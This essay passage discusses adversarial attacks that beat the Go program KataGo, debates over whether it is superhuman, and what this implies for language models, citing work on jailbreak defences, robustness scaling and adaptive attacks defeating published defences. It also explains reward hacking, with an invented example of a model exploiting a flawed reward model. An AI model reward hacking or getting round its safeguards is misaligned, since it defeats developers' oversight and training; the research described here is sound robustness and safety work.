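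Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an equally strong copy of itself may give a program too little incentive to explore unusual positions. They had not tested this by training a similar network another way, so the fault could also come from deep learning more generally. They also did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would handle rings correctly. They noted that another group had found that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was more robust than a convolutional network, though still vulnerable.

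### Why a fixed attack is easier to stop

All three experiments left KataGo or its transformer counterpart open to a new attack, but KataGo reliably learned to resist attacks it had already faced. Modest extra training would stop the cyclic-adversary if that adversary could not be trained further. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

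An attacker that can keep training has the advantage because it needs to find only one variation that KataGo has not learned to handle. Tseng and colleagues suggested that training KataGo on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually leave no such variation. That would require ways to find attacks with less computation, or a training method that lets KataGo learn more from each example. They also suggested updating KataGo while an attacker is still learning.

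In a comment under FAR.AI's post *Beyond the board*, Wu described how much rings can vary. They can differ in their size, the number and kind of their eyes, and how solidly their stones connect. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing another group for liberties or even contain another ring. These features can combine in many ways, and each can change the correct move.

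### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. He still called the underlying problem unsolved, since some unusual combination of a large ring and other features could make the network fail. The host said the research had come out "a year or two ago", so the undated interview probably took place before 2026.

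KataGo's networks have changed considerably since then. According to the update log on its training site, the project added two strong new networks in March and April 2026 and began using the second for self-play as well. The project has not announced a solution to the ring problem in the log, which goes back to January 2022.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis using KataGo, reported in its announcement *Transformers are here* that they play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. It gave no results for rings. The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't measure how often a newly trained adversary would beat the 2026 networks.

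## What does Wang conclude about superhuman AI, and do the objections hold?

Wang's conclusions about the Go results appear mainly in work he signed with others. The fullest statement for general readers is a FAR.AI post that he co-wrote in July 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, by Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023). Together with the Go paper and Wang's comment on LessWrong, it makes an argument with four premises:

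1. KataGo plays far above human level in ordinary games. The paper estimates that with 512 visits it leads the best human player by more than 500 Elo points, so the human would win at most about one game in 19.
2. According to the paper, KataGo's training against an opponent and its use of search should both have helped it to resist attack.
3. KataGo still loses in ways that an ordinary player would avoid. The paper demonstrates this with rings of stones.
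4. Other Go programs share the weakness. Wang argued this in his comment, and the 2023 post adds that Go enthusiasts have since used the ring attack to beat two more programs, Sai and FineArt.

The post concludes that "just because a system is capable does not mean it is robust." The paper argues that machine learning researchers should therefore invest in robust training and defences against attack.

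The premises do support the first of these conclusions. KataGo is a clear counterexample to the claim that sufficient capability always brings robustness, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all systems. But the premises don't show that capability contributes nothing. Additional search made KataGo harder to beat, though not hard enough. Elsewhere in the post, Gleave and colleagues say more carefully that worst-case robustness lags behind average-case capability, which leaves open the possibility that both are improving while the gap remains.

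The call for dedicated work also assumes that such work can succeed. The evidence from Go is mixed so far, since KataGo's developers have stopped particular attacks but not new variations of them.

Wang's comment makes narrower claims than the post. Writing for the team, he listed earlier weaknesses of Go programs, including the ladder (a long chase across the board) and an opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers had already found countermeasures to both. He asked whether Go programs with similar networks and training might learn similar shortcuts and so share the same flaws. He did not extend this hypothesis to AI in general.

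Wang's master's thesis is better evidence of his own views, because he wrote it alone. In it, he had already called for explicit work on robustness, on the basis of far simpler systems.

Wang also discussed the paper on Michaël Trazzi's podcast, *The Inside View* (Trazzi, 2024). According to the show notes, ICML had accepted the paper for an oral presentation. The notes link to the paper and a video but don't outline the conversation. The notes for a companion episode, *Kellin Pelrine on beating the strongest go AI*, list Wang's episode as the first part, "about the paper".

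### When the victim is an AI judge

The 2023 post gives two reasons to worry about flaws like KataGo's, one of which is deliberate attack. If an AI system runs critical infrastructure or trades automatically, people have an incentive to look for inputs that make it fail. Gleave and colleagues thought it unwise to use AI wherever security was critical, and they advised serious caution where safety was critical.

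The other concern is that one AI system could exploit another's flaws during training, without a human attacker. Developers often train an AI system with feedback from a second one, such as a reward model, a network that learns to score outputs roughly as people would. Training makes the first system more likely to produce outputs that score well. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad outputs, the first system can learn to produce those instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

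An example with invented numbers shows why a judge that is accurate on average may not be good enough. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 ordinary answers correctly, so it looks almost perfect in tests on them, but it gives top marks to any answer containing a certain odd phrase. If the system being trained happens to use the phrase once, the high score makes it more likely to use the phrase again. Before long nearly every answer contains the phrase, and the reward model is wrong about nearly all of them.

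The adversary's training against KataGo likewise reinforced whatever won. It did not distinguish good Go from a trick that worked only on KataGo, and the adversary learned the trick.

Developers can retrain a judge on the outputs that fooled it. The nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues suggests that this offers limited protection, because each improved KataGo lost to the next variation of the attack. But a reward model is a different kind of system, and the Go team did not test one, so their concern rests on an analogy.

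Gleave and colleagues note that many proposals for aligning AI with its users' goals rely on a "helper AI" to supply this feedback. They recommend research on fault-tolerant methods, which would still work when the helper makes mistakes.

### Did a computer win, or did Pelrine?

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* prompted an argument on LessWrong about who deserved credit for the wins. One commenter thought its framing was misleading because, although people could carry out a winning strategy against KataGo, a computer had found it, using training much like KataGo's own and a large amount of computation.

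The essay compares this with ordinary preparation for a chess match. A player facing Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, might study his games with a computer and find a refutation of an opening he likes. If the player then won with it, nobody would say the computer had beaten Carlsen. The player could equally have learned the refutation from a friend or a book.

The commenter replied that the comparison fails if the player can consult a simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program against it, because at some point the program is doing the winning. The essay's author answered that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning moves, so the program has to give the player something short enough to remember and general enough to use on a new board. The author argued that a human trainer who did that would be teaching strategy.

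Pelrine's games fit the author's description, because he had to adapt the method to each position without help. But the commenter was right about how the flaw was discovered. People had played against KataGo for years, yet Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary. His wins are therefore evidence that a person can use the flaw, but they provide little evidence of how easily a person could have found it.

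Training the adversary was expensive for an individual but affordable for a company or a government. After that, anyone good enough at Go could learn the method from a video, so the initial cost matters less for safety. Gleave and colleagues add that an attacker does not need access to the target's network if they can train against a sufficiently similar one.

A commenter under the LessWrong essay welcomed the discovery as a case of AI finding a weakness so that people could remove it. In his interview with Lantz, Nate Morse found such attacks "kind of boring" because they exploit only the current KataGo and developers can train the next one to resist them. He also believed that many more exist, including some that people would find much harder to understand than the ring.

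Morse's attitude makes sense for a Go player, who loses little if a program has an obscure flaw for a few months. It is less reassuring where a single failure does serious harm, because developers can only fix flaws they know about.

### Are Go programs unusually fragile?

Wang's team acknowledged some reason to suspect that they are. In Go, a very large group's survival can depend on a single liberty, so a small error about one group can lose the game. An opponent can also steer for a hundred moves towards the position where the error matters.

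The 2023 post answers part of this objection. The DeepMind team had found a different exploit in a different program, a replica of AlphaZero. Gleave and colleagues called the two results together strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. They may be right about AlphaZero, but both programs were built on self-play and search, so the results are little evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

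A better answer is that researchers had already fooled image classifiers and simulated robots when Go still looked like a possible exception. To show that Go is unusually fragile, a critic would need to point to capable systems that resist determined attackers without any dedicated work on robustness, and the LessWrong critics named none.

### Can a program that loses like this be superhuman?

The LessWrong essay originally said that Go had been "unsolved". Several commenters objected that a game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-sized board. The author then changed the title to say that there were probably no superhuman Go AIs. He thought the match score was what mattered, and a strong amateur had beaten the strongest programs.

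Another commenter instead called KataGo strongly superhuman unless its opponent knows its weakness. Wang's team used "superhuman" similarly, to mean that KataGo was stronger than the best people in ordinary games, which they estimated from its rating.

Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 tests KataGo's ordinary strength more directly, because he won without the ring attack. He played Black in all three games and placed two stones before KataGo's first move. 信報 reported that he began the final game with an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning.

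Shin lost the first game badly. KataGo opened with a strange move, and according to Morse, Shin became too defensive, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre. For the second game, he changed his approach and chose the Flying Dagger, which fills a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves, though at one stage he thought he was losing.

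The Flying Dagger was one of the old weaknesses that Wang had listed in 2023, but Shin used it differently. Morse explained that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to the Flying Dagger's complications, so he could play perfectly through a fight that would normally favour the program.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, in a Korean technology newspaper. He therefore gave back only 7 of his 18.5 points. Morse thought Shin gave up some of them deliberately to keep the position simple.

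Morse applied those 7 points to a game without the handicap, putting fair komi at about 7.5 points. He reasoned that if Shin played Black and KataGo received no komi, losing 7 points over the game would leave the result close. Morse called this absurd and did not really believe it. His doubt is reasonable, because a player who starts far ahead can avoid complications but often has to fight in an even game. 羊城晚报 noted that strong players facing AI generally do best to avoid fighting, which lets them keep the lead from their handicap.

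The conditions also helped Shin. He had far more time than KataGo, and the program could not calculate during his turns. Morse said the organisers had also left switched off a mode that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. He compared the match with casual games in which FineArt gives professionals two stones and still wins about 90% of the time, although the players have only a minute per move.

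Three games under these conditions can't measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that it is smaller than some people assumed and still favours KataGo. The strongest human player needed a head start to win, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten a KataGo-based program in 2023 after giving it a head start of nine stones. The two programs were different versions, but no plausible difference in their ordinary strength explains why the amateur did so much better.

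It is therefore reasonable to call KataGo superhuman if the word refers to ordinary games. If the word also meant having no exploitable flaws, nobody could apply it to a program without first proving that the program had none. The essay's author still had a reason to object, since people who hear that a system is superhuman may assume it no longer makes mistakes a beginner would notice.

### Did KataGo learn the concept of a liberty?

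The essay's author was more interested in what KataGo had learned. Liberties are among the most basic concepts in Go, and he had been certain that a program this strong would have learned them properly. He took its failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts fit the structure of the world so well that very different learners, including people and AI systems, will arrive at them.

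David Wu replied by recasting his liberty-counting hypothesis as a choice between two simple concepts. The number of different empty points next to a group is mathematically neater, but a running total passed from stone to stone is easier to compute. Programmers can implement the second by accident when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited, which works only if the network has no loops.

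One commenter thought this was still a serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If natural concepts attract every learner, a learner that comes close to one should end up learning the concept itself. KataGo seemed to have settled on something that matched the concept almost everywhere but failed badly when an opponent looked for the difference. Another commenter agreed that this weakened the hypothesis, but thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and that training for robustness would probably bring it closer.

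The attack itself may support the hypothesis. The adversary found a strategy that people can describe in terms of living groups and races to capture, and that Pelrine could learn. It could have won instead with reasonable-looking moves that no person could explain. However, Morse told Lantz that he thought the ring attack had become famous because it was easy to understand, and that he saw no reason why KataGo's other errors should be easy to understand too.

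The dispute assumes that KataGo represents liberties, but nobody has identified the calculation inside its network. Researchers do have a record of its behaviour, which bears on a question the essay left open. The author hoped that KataGo had only one or two faults, which extra training could remove, but feared that there would always be another exploit, however many faults the developers repaired. The results of later experiments by Tseng and colleagues were closer to what he feared.

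### Does the lesson apply to language models?

Language models learn mostly from text and from feedback on their answers, rather than through self-play like KataGo. If they also become more capable without becoming reliably robust, the cause can't be specific to Go.

Wang later worked on this problem. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), he and colleagues studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Preventing every kind of harmful help was an open problem, so they asked whether it would be easier to prevent just one. Safety training, adversarial training and filters on inputs and outputs all failed to solve even this narrower problem. Their own defence, a classifier that examines the whole conversation, did better but still failed in some cases.

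Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Tseng and Gleave, tested how model size affects robustness in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They attacked models ranging from under 20 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Size did help with adversarial training, because larger models needed fewer examples to learn from it. Attackers still gained more from extra computation than defenders did, though the trend suggested that this might eventually reverse for very large models.

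These results support the paper's call for dedicated work more directly than the Go experiments do. Greater capability made the defensive training more effective but did not make it unnecessary.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the researchers designed attacks for each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. KataGo's repairs had followed the same pattern. The models in all three studies are old by the standards of late 2026, so these attack success rates don't measure how easily someone could attack a current system.
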